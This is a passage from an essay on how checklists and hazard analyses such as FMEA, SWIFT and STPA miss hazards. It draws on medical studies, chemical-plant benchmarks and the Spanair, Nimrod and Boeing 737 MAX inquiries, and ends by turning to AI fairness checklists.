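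Kwaan and colleagues judged from the medical records of 13 wrong-site operations that a standard procedure for verifying the site might have prevented eight of them. That is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight and assumes that staff would have carried out the check properly. The Colorado observations give some support for that assumption, because teams confirmed the site in 91% of the operations where it mattered.

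Biffl and colleagues argue that proper verification should eliminate operations on the wrong patient or site. This seems too strong. If a clinic writes "left knee" instead of "right knee" on the form and the team checks the site against that form, everyone can agree on the wrong knee. The WHO checklist reduces this risk by having the patient confirm the site before anaesthesia, since the patient doesn't depend on the form. This works much less well when the patient is unconscious or confused.

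There is also little direct evidence of how many faults the checks catch. Biffl and colleagues write that the literature doesn't show how often a checklist reveals or averts an error. De Vries and colleagues (2012) report that staff using a longer Dutch checklist had recorded catching at least one problem on about 41% of 6,313 forms. But nobody knows how many problems the staff missed, so this isn't a detection rate.

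When objects are left inside patients, the weak point may be the count itself. Gawande and colleagues found that in most cases where staff had counted, they believed the final count was correct. The risk was also much higher in emergencies and when the surgeon changed the plan during the operation, so these errors were often compound failures. If staff miscount without realizing it, a nurse who announces at the sign-out that the count is complete has still followed the checklist correctly. To catch the error, the team needs a check that doesn't rely on counting, so some hospitals use X-rays or sponges with radio tags.

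## How complete hazard analyses are

A hazard review can help people decide what goes on a checklist. But nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check a review against, so researchers have to test reviews indirectly. One simple test is to have two teams analyse the same system and compare the hazards they find.

### Two teams, one system

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two hospital teams that had each carried out an FMEA of how doctors and nurses prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The teams came from two hospitals in the same English health service trust and divided the process into much the same steps. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. A manager who read only one list would have missed 33 failures that the other team had thought of, although the two hospitals may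 have had somewhat different weak points.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team used a healthcare version of FMEA. The other used SWIFT, a quicker technique in which a facilitator goes through the process asking questions such as "What if nobody obtained the patient list?" Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both teams worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, with the same experienced facilitators.

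The FMEA team found 72 risks and the SWIFT team found 61. If partial matches count as half, the FMEA team found about 37% of the SWIFT team's risks, and the SWIFT team found about 32% of the FMEA team's. The FMEA team marked twelve of its risks as both top-rated and worth analysing further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT team's list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

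The SWIFT session took two hours and the FMEA took six, and different people took part, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of time and team. It still shows that a team can easily feel it has covered the main dangers when another team would have added many more.

### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards neither team found. Suppose team A finds 30 hazards in the subscription company's system, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Team B therefore found 12 of A's 30 hazards, or 40%. If it is equally good at finding the hazards that A missed, its 24 hazards are 40% of the total, so the total is

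30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, which leaves 18 that neither found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

For the two antibiotic teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures. They found 83 between them, so they would have missed about 64. Potts and colleagues used a slightly corrected version of the formula and estimated that the warfarin service had 190 risks in total. The two workshops found about 110 of these, which would leave about 80 unidentified.

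These estimates depend heavily on how researchers decide whether two hazards are the same. Potts and colleagues called one team's "unaware of patient transport needs" and the other's "unaware of special patient requirements" a partial match. With their version of the formula, counting every partial match as a full match would reduce the estimate from 190 to about 150, and counting none would raise it to about 260.

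The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the teams miss hazards independently, and real teams tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the company has 90 hazards, 30 easy to think of and 60 hard. Team A finds 20 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, and team B finds 16 and 8. Within each group, the teams find hazards independently. The expected overlap is then 20 × 16 / 30 ≈ 10.7 easy hazards and 10 × 8 / 60 ≈ 1.3 hard ones, for a total of 12. The list sizes and overlap are the same as before, so the formula still gives 60 hazards with 18 missed, but the teams have missed 48.

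This happens because both teams tend to find the easy hazards, which makes the overlap large and the search look thorough. Hazards that neither team could find don't affect the formula, so the estimate would still be 60 if the company had another hundred of them.

In the warfarin study, both workshops largely overlooked communication with other services, especially family doctors, because their shared diagram covered only the tasks under the service's own control. Earlier investigations of incidents at the service had identified this communication as a major problem. Neither team mentioned needle injuries or the possibility that a patient's paper and electronic records might differ. The FMEA team raised the general question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set the discussion aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

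The estimate can also be too high. If the teams deliberately look in different places, or use methods that lead them to different hazards, their findings will overlap less than those of two independent teams. That may have happened to some extent in the warfarin study. But when both teams have similar training and work from the same diagram, it is probably safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

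### Comparing the lists with real incidents

Incident records can reveal some of the hazards that both teams missed. Shebl and colleagues compared the two antibiotic FMEAs with the trust's incident reports for the previous three years. They found 22 relevant incidents, and 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven involved a missed dose and two involved a prescription for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

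Missed doses were the most commonly reported failure, yet neither team had included them. Perhaps the staff concentrated on drugs being given incorrectly and overlooked doses that were never given. A team using FMEA asks how each step can fail, but its members still have to think of the answers.

The 59% is imprecise because it is based on only 22 incidents. The researchers also checked the lists against incidents that had happened before the teams met, so they didn't test whether an FMEA can predict future incidents. In one respect, this makes the omission more worrying, because a search of the trust's own records would have revealed it.

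However, the teams may have been right about many failures that never appeared in the reports. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which a hospital's reporting system captured about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' notes, and another in which staff reported about 1% of prescribing errors. The reports would also omit a real but very rare hazard if it didn't occur during those three years. So incident records can prove that an analysis missed something, but they are a poor guide to how well it covered rare failures.

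### How far apart the estimates are

After a team lists hazards, engineers usually estimate how likely each one is to decide where to spend money. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised several exercises to see how well such estimates agree. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of them, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and sequences of events. In the exercise on common-cause failures, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of a German nuclear reactor (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987).

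In an early exercise on system reliability, each team gave an error range as well as a best estimate. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) point out in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that these ranges were much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates. The teams apparently allowed for uncertainty in their data, but much less for the chance that another competent team would analyse the system differently.

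Lauridsen and colleagues coordinated a later exercise in which seven teams analysed a plant that stores ammonia, a toxic gas. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and a government regulator. They had the same documents, visited the plant and could ask the staff questions. Six of the teams gave numerical estimates of how often certain accidents would happen. The table shows the highest and lowest estimates for some of these accidents, converted into the average number of years between accidents.

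| Accident | Highest estimate: once in | Lowest estimate: once in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 480 years | 6.7 million years | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 210,000 years | 670 million years | 3,133 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 125 years | 77,000 years | 615 |
| Refrigerated storage tank bursts | 1 million years | 100 million years | 100 |
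| Ten-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 220,000 years | 1.25 million years | 6 |

Some of these differences arose because teams used different databases, or took different numbers from the same one. Others arose because teams missed possible causes, just as they miss hazards when listing them. In the original estimates, the highest figure for the truck's unloading arm came mostly from causes other than mechanical failure and excess pressure, such as the arm moving too far. A team that misses a cause underestimates how likely the accident is.

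However, Lauridsen and colleagues report that all seven teams identified the most important accidents, and that the six that gave numbers agreed closely on which were the most and least likely. This is encouraging if the main aim is to decide which hazard to tackle first. But the important accidents at an ammonia plant are mostly bursting tanks and breaking pipes, which any chemical engineer would know about. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against applying this finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they reveal possible hazards and ways to prevent them.

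The seventh team counted the independent failures needed for each accident instead of estimating probabilities, and treated accidents that needed more failures as less likely. It ranked the bursting truck tank among the most likely accidents, although all the other teams considered it the least likely. It ranked the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, although four of the other six teams considered that the most likely.

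The seventh team mistakenly ignored how often each condition occurs. Three independent conditions that are each present one day in ten will coincide about one day in 1,000, while a single component might fail only once in a million days. A compound failure can therefore be much more common than a failure with one cause, and a review that discards every hazard needing three conditions may discard some of the most likely ones.

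Eleven teams took part in an earlier ammonia exercise, described in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008), and even teams that used the same general method got different results. Boring and colleagues also note that none of the chemical plant exercises compared the estimates with real data, so we can't tell from them which team was closest to the truth. A later study of human error, described in *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*, did make that comparison, but it tested predictions of how crews would perform and didn't measure how many hazards a review finds.

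### Why FMEA passes over combinations

In an FMEA, the analyst scores each failure on its own. The score is usually the product of three numbers from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard the failure is to detect. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* explains that teams then choose a cut-off and try to reduce the risk of every failure that scores above it.

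The subscription company's table might contain these rows, with invented scores.

| Failure | Effect if everything else works | Severity | Probability | Hard to detect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup program stops halfway | One day's copy is incomplete, but the database is intact | 3 | 4 | 6 | 72 |
| Agent issues a wrong bulk deletion | The approver rejects it | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |
| Approver stops reading the commands | Nothing, as long as the commands are right | 1 | 6 | 8 | 48 |

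If the cut-off is 100, the company doesn't need to do anything about these failures. But if all three happen in the same week, the company permanently loses customer records, which might deserve a severity of 10. No row gets that score, because each failure is scored as if the other safeguards work.

A careful analyst can get around this by writing down the worst effect a failure could have, or by adding a row for the combination. Writing down the worst effect works quite well for a few safeguards, but if the analyst assumes that everything else could be broken, almost every row gets a high severity and the scores no longer help set priorities. Adding a row for every combination would make the table far too long.

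The scoring also gives rare failures lower priority. A failure with severity 10, probability 1 and detection 5 scores 50, while a nuisance with severity 3, probability 9 and detection 5 scores 135. Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the ratings because they only show order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. In one of their examples, two failures score 192, one from 3 × 8 × 8 and the other from 8 × 3 × 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first score but only 24 to the second, although the second failure is already much more severe.

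Teams with little time may not get to rare failures. At a training seminar on FMEA for radiotherapy, groups had little time for discussion and mostly listed common failures, according to *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*.

### How a fault tree handles the same combination

In the fault tree for the same database, records are permanently lost only if a bad command is mistakenly approved and either the backups are failing or nobody notices the deletion for a week. A reliable approval step would therefore prevent the loss in both cases, while fixing the backups would prevent it only in the first.

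The analyst can also estimate how often the loss will happen. Suppose the agent issues 20 bad commands a year and the approver lets 5% of them through, causing one wrongful deletion a year. If the backups are failing 2% of the time and staff notice a deletion too late 3% of the time, the chance that no usable copy exists is about 5%. The company should then expect to lose records about once in 20 years.

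This assumes the conditions are independent. But perhaps half the mistaken approvals happen in weeks when the staff are overloaded and notice deletions too late 30% of the time. The chance of late notice after a mistaken approval is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 16.5%, and the company should expect to lose records about once every five and a half years. That is almost four times the earlier risk, even though the tree looks the same and every branch is correct.

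The calculation also leaves out any cause that is missing from the tree, and the experiments with car mechanics suggest that even experienced people often don't notice such gaps.

### Finding a danger when nothing has failed

Suppose the database agent splits large jobs into batches of 100 records, because larger commands tend to time out. If it wrongly decides to delete 5,000 accounts, it sends 50 commands. None of them needs approval, because staff only have to approve commands that touch more than 100 records.

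An analyst using STPA starts with the loss to prevent, here the permanent loss of customer records. She then draws the control structure, in which staff send requests to the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, and an approval step can hold a command back. Next she lists the ways each control action can be unsafe, such as the approval step letting through a deletion that affects thousands of records. Finally, she asks how this could happen even if the approval step works as designed, and may realise that it counts the records in each command, not in the whole job.

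An FMEA has no obvious place for this hazard because no part fails. The approval step meets its specification, the database carries out valid commands, and the batches are a sensible way to avoid time-outs. An FMEA team might still think of the hazard, especially if it listed failures of functions, such as sending large deletions to a person for approval, as well as failures of parts, but the method would do less to prompt this.

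STPA still relies heavily on the analyst's imagination. The categories of unsafe action prompt her to consider a missing approval, but don't direct her to batches. If she doesn't know how the agent handles large jobs, she may write only "the approval software crashes." She also has to decide what to include in the control structure. If she leaves out the billing team, she is unlikely to discover that it uses the word "closed" differently from the agent, just as the teams at the warfarin service overlooked family doctors who weren't on their diagram.

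The search for scenarios also has no natural stopping point. STPA doesn't assign probabilities, which avoids the false precision of the ammonia estimates. But if an analyst finds 300 scenarios, a release review with a deadline needs some other way to decide which matter most.

### Does STPA find more hazards?

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in every evaluation they describe, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. In some cases the analysts didn't know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This would be excellent evidence, because the results could be checked against a real cause that nobody on the team had chosen. But Leveson invented STPA and the handbook exists to teach it, so independent tests would be much more persuasive, especially if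 they included accidents chosen before anyone knew how well each method would do.

Abdulkhaleq and a colleague ran a more controlled comparison, in which 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems, one of which controlled train doors. The students came up with more software safety requirements using STPA, but they also took longer. They didn't find any of the methods significantly easier to use than the others. Abdulkhaleq also wrote a thesis that builds on STPA, so at least one of the experimenters had a stake in the method. A longer list of requirements also doesn't necessarily cover more hazards, since several requirements can address the same one.

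Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) were less favourable to STPA in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid hitting the vehicle in front, and found similar results. This is surprising if FMEA really can't reveal interactions. Good analysts may notice interactions with either method and record them wherever they fit. But Sulaman's group had already published an STPA of the same system before making the comparison, so what it learned from the STPA may have helped it with the FMEA. One case study isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

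Other studies compare what the methods produce. In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared two methods for deriving safety requirements for systems that interact and depend heavily on software. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023) applied STPA and HAZOP to container-handling machinery. Such case studies can show what kinds of hazard each method identifies, but they can't give a detection rate when nobody knows how many hazards the system has.

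STPA probably finds some interactions that a routine FMEA would miss, but there is little independent evidence of how many. The people who do the analysis may matter as much as the method. The two antibiotic teams both used FMEA, and each missed about two-thirds of the failures the other listed.

Using more than one method should help, and Potts and colleagues recommend it. In their study, the two-hour SWIFT session would have added nearly 40 risks to the 72 from the FMEA. But many organisations use only one method, as did 49 of the 62 studies in the radiation therapy review. A second workshop also won't do much about a shared blind spot if it starts from the same diagram. At the warfarin service, the second team would probably have learned more from the existing incident investigations, which had already identified the problem with family doctors.

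## Accident inquiries: reviews that were completed and missed the hazard

Official inquiries into major accidents can be far more detailed than the incident investigations at the warfarin service. Investigators can often work out what a check required, who completed it, and what that person would have seen if they had looked. They did so for a Spanish airliner, a British military aircraft and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

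### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid with its flaps retracted, along with its slats, which do a similar job on the front edge of the wing. It stalled at once and hit the ground about ten seconds later. Of the 172 people on board, 154 died.

The crew had already taxied to the runway once that day, with the flaps set correctly. They turned back because an outside temperature probe had heated to 104 °C, according to CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2011), the official Spanish accident investigation. Mechanics disconnected the probe's heater, which the rules allowed because nobody expected icing. The crew then prepared the aircraft a second time, running late and in a hot cockpit.

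The investigators counted four chances to get the flaps right.

| Chance | What the crew should have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Setup after starting the engines | Move the flap lever | The captain didn't ask for flaps and the first officer didn't set them |
| "After Start" checklist | Check the lever and the indicator lights | The captain interrupted before the last item, the flaps, to have the first officer request permission to taxi |
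| "Taxi" checklist | Review the flap setting in a briefing | The crew skipped the briefing |
| "Takeoff Imminent" checklist | Read the flap angle from the display | The first officer said "eleven" |

The display almost certainly showed zero at that point, so an accurate answer to the last item would have stopped the takeoff. CIAIAC thinks the first officer said the number he was used to seeing, like the pilots who answered without looking on Berman's flights. He was also preoccupied with whether the automatic throttle would work. The captain couldn't check the first officer's answer because he was looking outside to line up with the runway.

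An alarm should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but it did not, and the investigators could not establish why. They suspected a relay that signals to several systems whether the aircraft is on the ground. It also controls the probe's heater, which should come on only in flight. If the relay wrongly signals that the aircraft is in the air, it can heat the probe and disable the alarm. When investigators cut the power to this relay on a similar aircraft, the alarm did not sound, and the only abnormal reading in the cockpit was a high probe temperature.

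Boeing had records of 90 overheating probes on such aircraft, and engineers had traced 72 of them to this relay. But tests on the relay from the wreckage found damage that would explain the overheating probe and not the silent alarm. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the relay caused both faults. If it did, the overheating probe was the only visible sign that the alarm was dead, and the crew and mechanics responded by disconnecting the heater, unaware that the two faults were linked.

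A test of the alarm before the flight might have revealed the fault, but Spanair required one only before the first flight of the day. In the 1987 Detroit crash, an aircraft of the same type took off without flaps, and its alarm had no electrical power. The manufacturer then advised airlines to test the alarm before every flight. Spanair had inherited its checklists from the Scandinavian airline SAS, which received this advice but did not adopt it. In 1988 a Delta Boeing 727 also took off without flaps and crashed at Dallas, killing 14 people. Its crew had run through the checklist and reported that the flaps were set, and a faulty switch kept the alarm from sounding.

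US regulators had classed these alarms as non-essential because they only backed up the crew, so the alarms did not need a duplicate or a failure light. Yet airlines were forbidden to start a flight with the alarm out of order, which CIAIAC reasonably calls inconsistent. The regulators were relying on the crew to check the flaps themselves, but the crew could take a silent alarm as a sign that the flaps were set.

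### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

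Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary, describes design flaws that built up over two decades. In 1969 engineers fitted a duct that carried hot air from the engines close to fuel tanks and pipes. In 1979 they added a cooling system that used the same hot air, and in 1989 they added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight, which could make fuel overflow. The compartment that caught fire had no fire detector or extinguisher, and the crew couldn't get into it.

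The Nimrod also had a safety case, drawn up by the defence company BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review figures in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. For each part of the aircraft, BAE and the project team sensibly asked whether fuel could meet something hot enough to ignite it, and how likely that was. Hazard 73 on their list was the one that later destroyed the aircraft.

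The safety case called a fuel leak "improbable", meaning that it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet, but an RAF board of inquiry later found that the fleet had averaged about 40 leaks a year since 1983. Most of those leaks were presumably nowhere near a hot duct, but anyone who had looked up the number would have had to examine the hazard much more carefully.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including number 73, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's summary. The review found that the company presented the work as finished without telling its customer how much remained. The ministry's team later rated hazard 73 as tolerable. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.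 People who believe this will tend to use a safety case to write down why the aircraft is safe, which Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* calls a "documentary rather than analytical exercise".

The Nimrod's engineers listed the hazard but never properly worked out how dangerous it was, whereas the antibiotic and warfarin teams left hazards off their lists.

### Boeing 737 MAX

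Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people on board. Each began with false readings from one sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this angle seemed too high, a new software function called MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

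Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. They classed this failure as "major" in normal flight, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". US guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion, and never from a single fault. The "major" rating therefore made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor.

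The rating depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would quickly notice the nose dropping, pull back, correct the stabiliser with a switch and, if the problem continued, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. If MCAS misfired once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in 100 failed to regain control, the aircraft would crash for this reason once in 10 million hours, a hundred times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures. So Boeing needed to be extremely confident in its assumption.

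Boeing did test how pilots responded in a simulator, but its engineers produced the failure by moving the simulated stabiliser directly, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). This left out the other effects of a false sensor reading, though it seems a sensible way to study how pilots respond whatever the cause. On the Lion Air flight, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake from takeoff to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew therefore faced several apparent problems with different checklists, whereas Boeing's test pilots saw none of these warnings and had one fairly clear problem to handle.

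How Boeing divided the analysis helps explain why nobody assessed the alerts together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The company could analyse a sensor error and a moving stabiliser separately, without asking what a pilot would face if the first caused the second. The FMEA table for the customer database has the same weakness.

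Some people at Boeing had come close to identifying the hazard. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a misfiring MCAS and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. Boeing still kept the single sensor and its assumption that pilots would react within a few seconds.

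### How checking becomes ritual

Some of the people involved in these cases may have been careless or dishonest, but researchers have described several ways in which conscientious people can also complete checks and find nothing. Each leaves a sign that someone could look for before an accident.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the next judgement easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules, although people now often use the phrase for cutting corners. The warning sign is that an organisation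 finds damage it had previously ruled out, then changes its definition of acceptable damage instead of changing the part. The Nimrod fits this reasonably well, if people had come to see 40 leaks a year as normal for an old aircraft.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described another mechanism in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors seldom have time to inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it, which mostly means procedures, records and signatures. The organisation then puts its effort into producing good records. Outsiders feel reassured, though nobody may have examined what worries them. One sign of this problem is a review that can be completed without seeing the system in use or talking to anyone who uses it.

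Inspections by Spain's aviation authority seem to have missed problems with Spanair's checklists. Two months before the crash, three inspectors spent two days examining all of the airline's flight operations, including its aircraft manuals. CIAIAC, Spain's accident investigator, notes that they can't have had much time for the checklists, and neither this inspection nor any other since 2003 recorded a problem with them. An internal audit after the crash found that Spanair had no set policy for writing or using checklists. When it changed a checklist, it didn't compare the new version with the manufacturer's or assess the risks.

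*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes what an organisation does in the name of safety from whether its operations become safer. A company might hold hazard workshops because they satisfy a regulator, reassure customers or show staff that managers care. Those can all be good reasons, and they can keep the workshops going for years even if nothing changes in how the work is done. One way to check for this could be to take fifty findings from past reviews and count how many led to a different design, tool or way of working. The Nimrod safety case would have done very poorly on this test because it left so many hazards open.

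Rae and Rob Alexander (2017) go a step further in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*. They are concerned with activities that make people more confident without being capable of revealing a problem. We can see the danger with some simple probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an aircraft has a serious fire hazard, and managers believe that a review would find such a hazard nine times out of ten. If the review finds nothing (and never raises false alarms), the remaining chance is

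(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

But if the review could never have found the hazard, the chance is still 10%. The managers now think the aircraft is about nine times safer than it is. If they cancel a useful inspection because of the review, they are worse off than if they had done no review.

The sign that a check can't detect a hazard is that nobody can say beforehand what result would change the plan. Boeing's simulator test could have shown that pilots were unable to cope with a moving stabiliser, but not that the other alerts would confuse them. In Madrid, the first officer would probably have said "eleven" wherever the flaps were, so his answer was almost useless as a check on their position.

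Lack of feedback can also make people less careful about a check. Some pilots, for example, stop looking at switches that are nearly always set correctly. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) adds that pilots are especially likely to drop checks when they are busy, which is when they most need them.

### What accident reports leave out

These theories explain the three cases rather well, which is a reason for caution. Everyone who studied the cases already knew how they ended.

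Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable. Fischhoff (1975) showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* by having people read a short description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34% on average, compared with 57% for those who had read that the British won. In a further experiment, people showed a similar bias even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know the result.

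This may have affected Haddon-Cave. According to his review, a competent safety case would have led people to identify and deal with the fire risks, and the aircraft would not have been lost. But competent teams miss many hazards, as the two antibiotic teams did. His claim is more believable, though, because hazard 73 was already on the list.

Documents written before an accident are the best protection against hindsight bias. The manufacturer's 1987 advice and the Boeing engineer's email show that people had recognised these dangers without knowing what would happen. But investigators find such documents by searching a huge number of records for the warnings that turned out to be right. An engineer at Boeing in 2015 might have seen hundreds of worried questions about the new aircraft, most of them about problems that never occurred. To judge how clear the warning was, we'd need to know how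 many similar warnings were not followed by an accident, and inquiries seldom count them.

Inquiries also lack a comparison with uneventful flights. On Berman's 60 flights, pilots repeatedly answered without looking, and nobody crashed. If one of those aircraft had crashed for an unrelated reason, an investigator could easily have found a lapse and blamed it. The same problem affects explanations for the lapses. CIAIAC puts much weight on the captain's hurry, and an earlier US study of accidents blamed on crews also linked errors to late flights. But Dismukes and Berman did not find more deviations on flights that were running late. Sixty flights are too few to settle the matter, and the captain in Madrid was clearly impatient, but being late may be less dangerous in general than accident reports suggest.

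Dismukes and Berman count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of the 27, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist didn't catch it. We can't calculate the checklists' failure rate from this, because nobody knows how many forgotten tasks they caught.

Voluntary reports give some idea of how many accidents were avoided. CIAIAC searched a NASA database for reports of takeoffs and initial climbs between 1988 and 2009 in which the flaps were a relevant factor. It found 365, and in 88 of them an alarm had warned the crew that the flaps were wrongly set after the crew's own checks had failed. The real number must be higher than 88, since many pilots never file a report. Looking only at the accidents in Detroit, Dallas and Madrid might therefore give the impression that these alarms hardly ever work.

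Sometimes the pilots rescue themselves. In 2005, a Boeing 737 took off from Washington without flaps after a tripped circuit breaker had silenced the alarm. At about 100 feet the control column began to shake, and the first officer realised what was wrong and extended the flaps. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. In the aircraft's log, they recorded some of the alerts but not the shaking column or how they had stopped the nose from dropping, so the next crew didn't learn what was most useful to know about the aircraft.

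COPAC, Spain's professional body for airline pilots, argues in its *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) that parts of the official Spanair report lead readers to misinterpret its conclusions. COPAC has an interest in how much blame falls on pilots, but investigators have to choose which of many conditions to call causes, and reasonable people can choose differently. The Spanair investigators listed the crew's errors as causes and the silent alarm as a contributing factor.

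Inquiries are therefore good evidence that people can complete a check and still miss a hazard, even one that someone has already identified. They are weak evidence of how often this happens. They may also make ignored warnings look more common than they are, since it is much easier to prove that people ignored a warning than that nobody could have thought of the danger. A fairer test of the Nimrod explanation would examine the safety cases of similar aircraft that never crashed. If those also left 40% of their hazards open, then unfinished safety cases are common and only occasionally lead to fatal accidents.

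### What routine is good for

Another objection is that "ritual" may be the wrong complaint, because repeating fixed words or actions can help people concentrate. Japanese railway workers point at each signal and say aloud what it shows. In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, pointing and calling reduced errors from 2.38 to 0.38 per 100 actions. The task was much simpler than driving a train, and it isn't clear how long the benefit lasts once the movements become automatic. But the method makes it harder to answer without looking, because people have to point at what they are describing.

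Routines also create shared expectations, so people can notice when a step is missing. The Spanair crash was partly a breakdown of routine. The captain normally asked for flaps once the ground staff had signalled that the area was clear, and the first officer then set them. CIAIAC thinks the first officer didn't set them because the captain never made the usual request. A stricter routine, in which the crew couldn't request permission to taxi until both had called out the flap setting, might well have prevented the accident. But a person who acts only on a familiar cue is more likely to forget when something interrupts the sequence, so routine was probably also part of the problem.

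A scheduled pause can also give junior staff permission to object. A nurse or first officer can more easily raise a concern when asked for one than interrupt a superior who is already at work. The intensive-care units in Michigan went further by letting staff stop a doctor who skipped a step. Even a check that rarely finds anything may be worth keeping for this reason, if people can use it in practice to stop the work.

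Checklists and hazard reviews don't always catch rare, compound failures. In July 2009, less than a year after the Madrid crash, the crew of another Spanair aircraft noticed a hot temperature probe while taxiing at Palma de Mallorca. They remembered the accident and ran the new test of the takeoff alarm, and the alarm failed. The crew confirmed that the flaps were set correctly, noted the fault in the log and took off for Barcelona. Mechanics there tested the alarm again and found nothing wrong, but they replaced the relay anyway, and the probe did not overheat again.

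## Hazard analysis and rare-behaviour tests applied to AI

People can look for an AI system's failures before release by studying its design or its behaviour. Researchers have adapted checklists and hazard reviews from older industries to study design, and have developed statistical forecasts and simulated conversations to study behaviour.

### Checklists and interviews with practitioners

Some early research on AI checklists was about fairness. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a checklist with 48 people who worked on AI products. Participants thought a checklist could turn informal efforts into a regular process and support individuals who raised concerns, but worried that teams would just tick the boxes. The study didn't test whether teams with the checklist found more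 unfair behaviour than teams without it.

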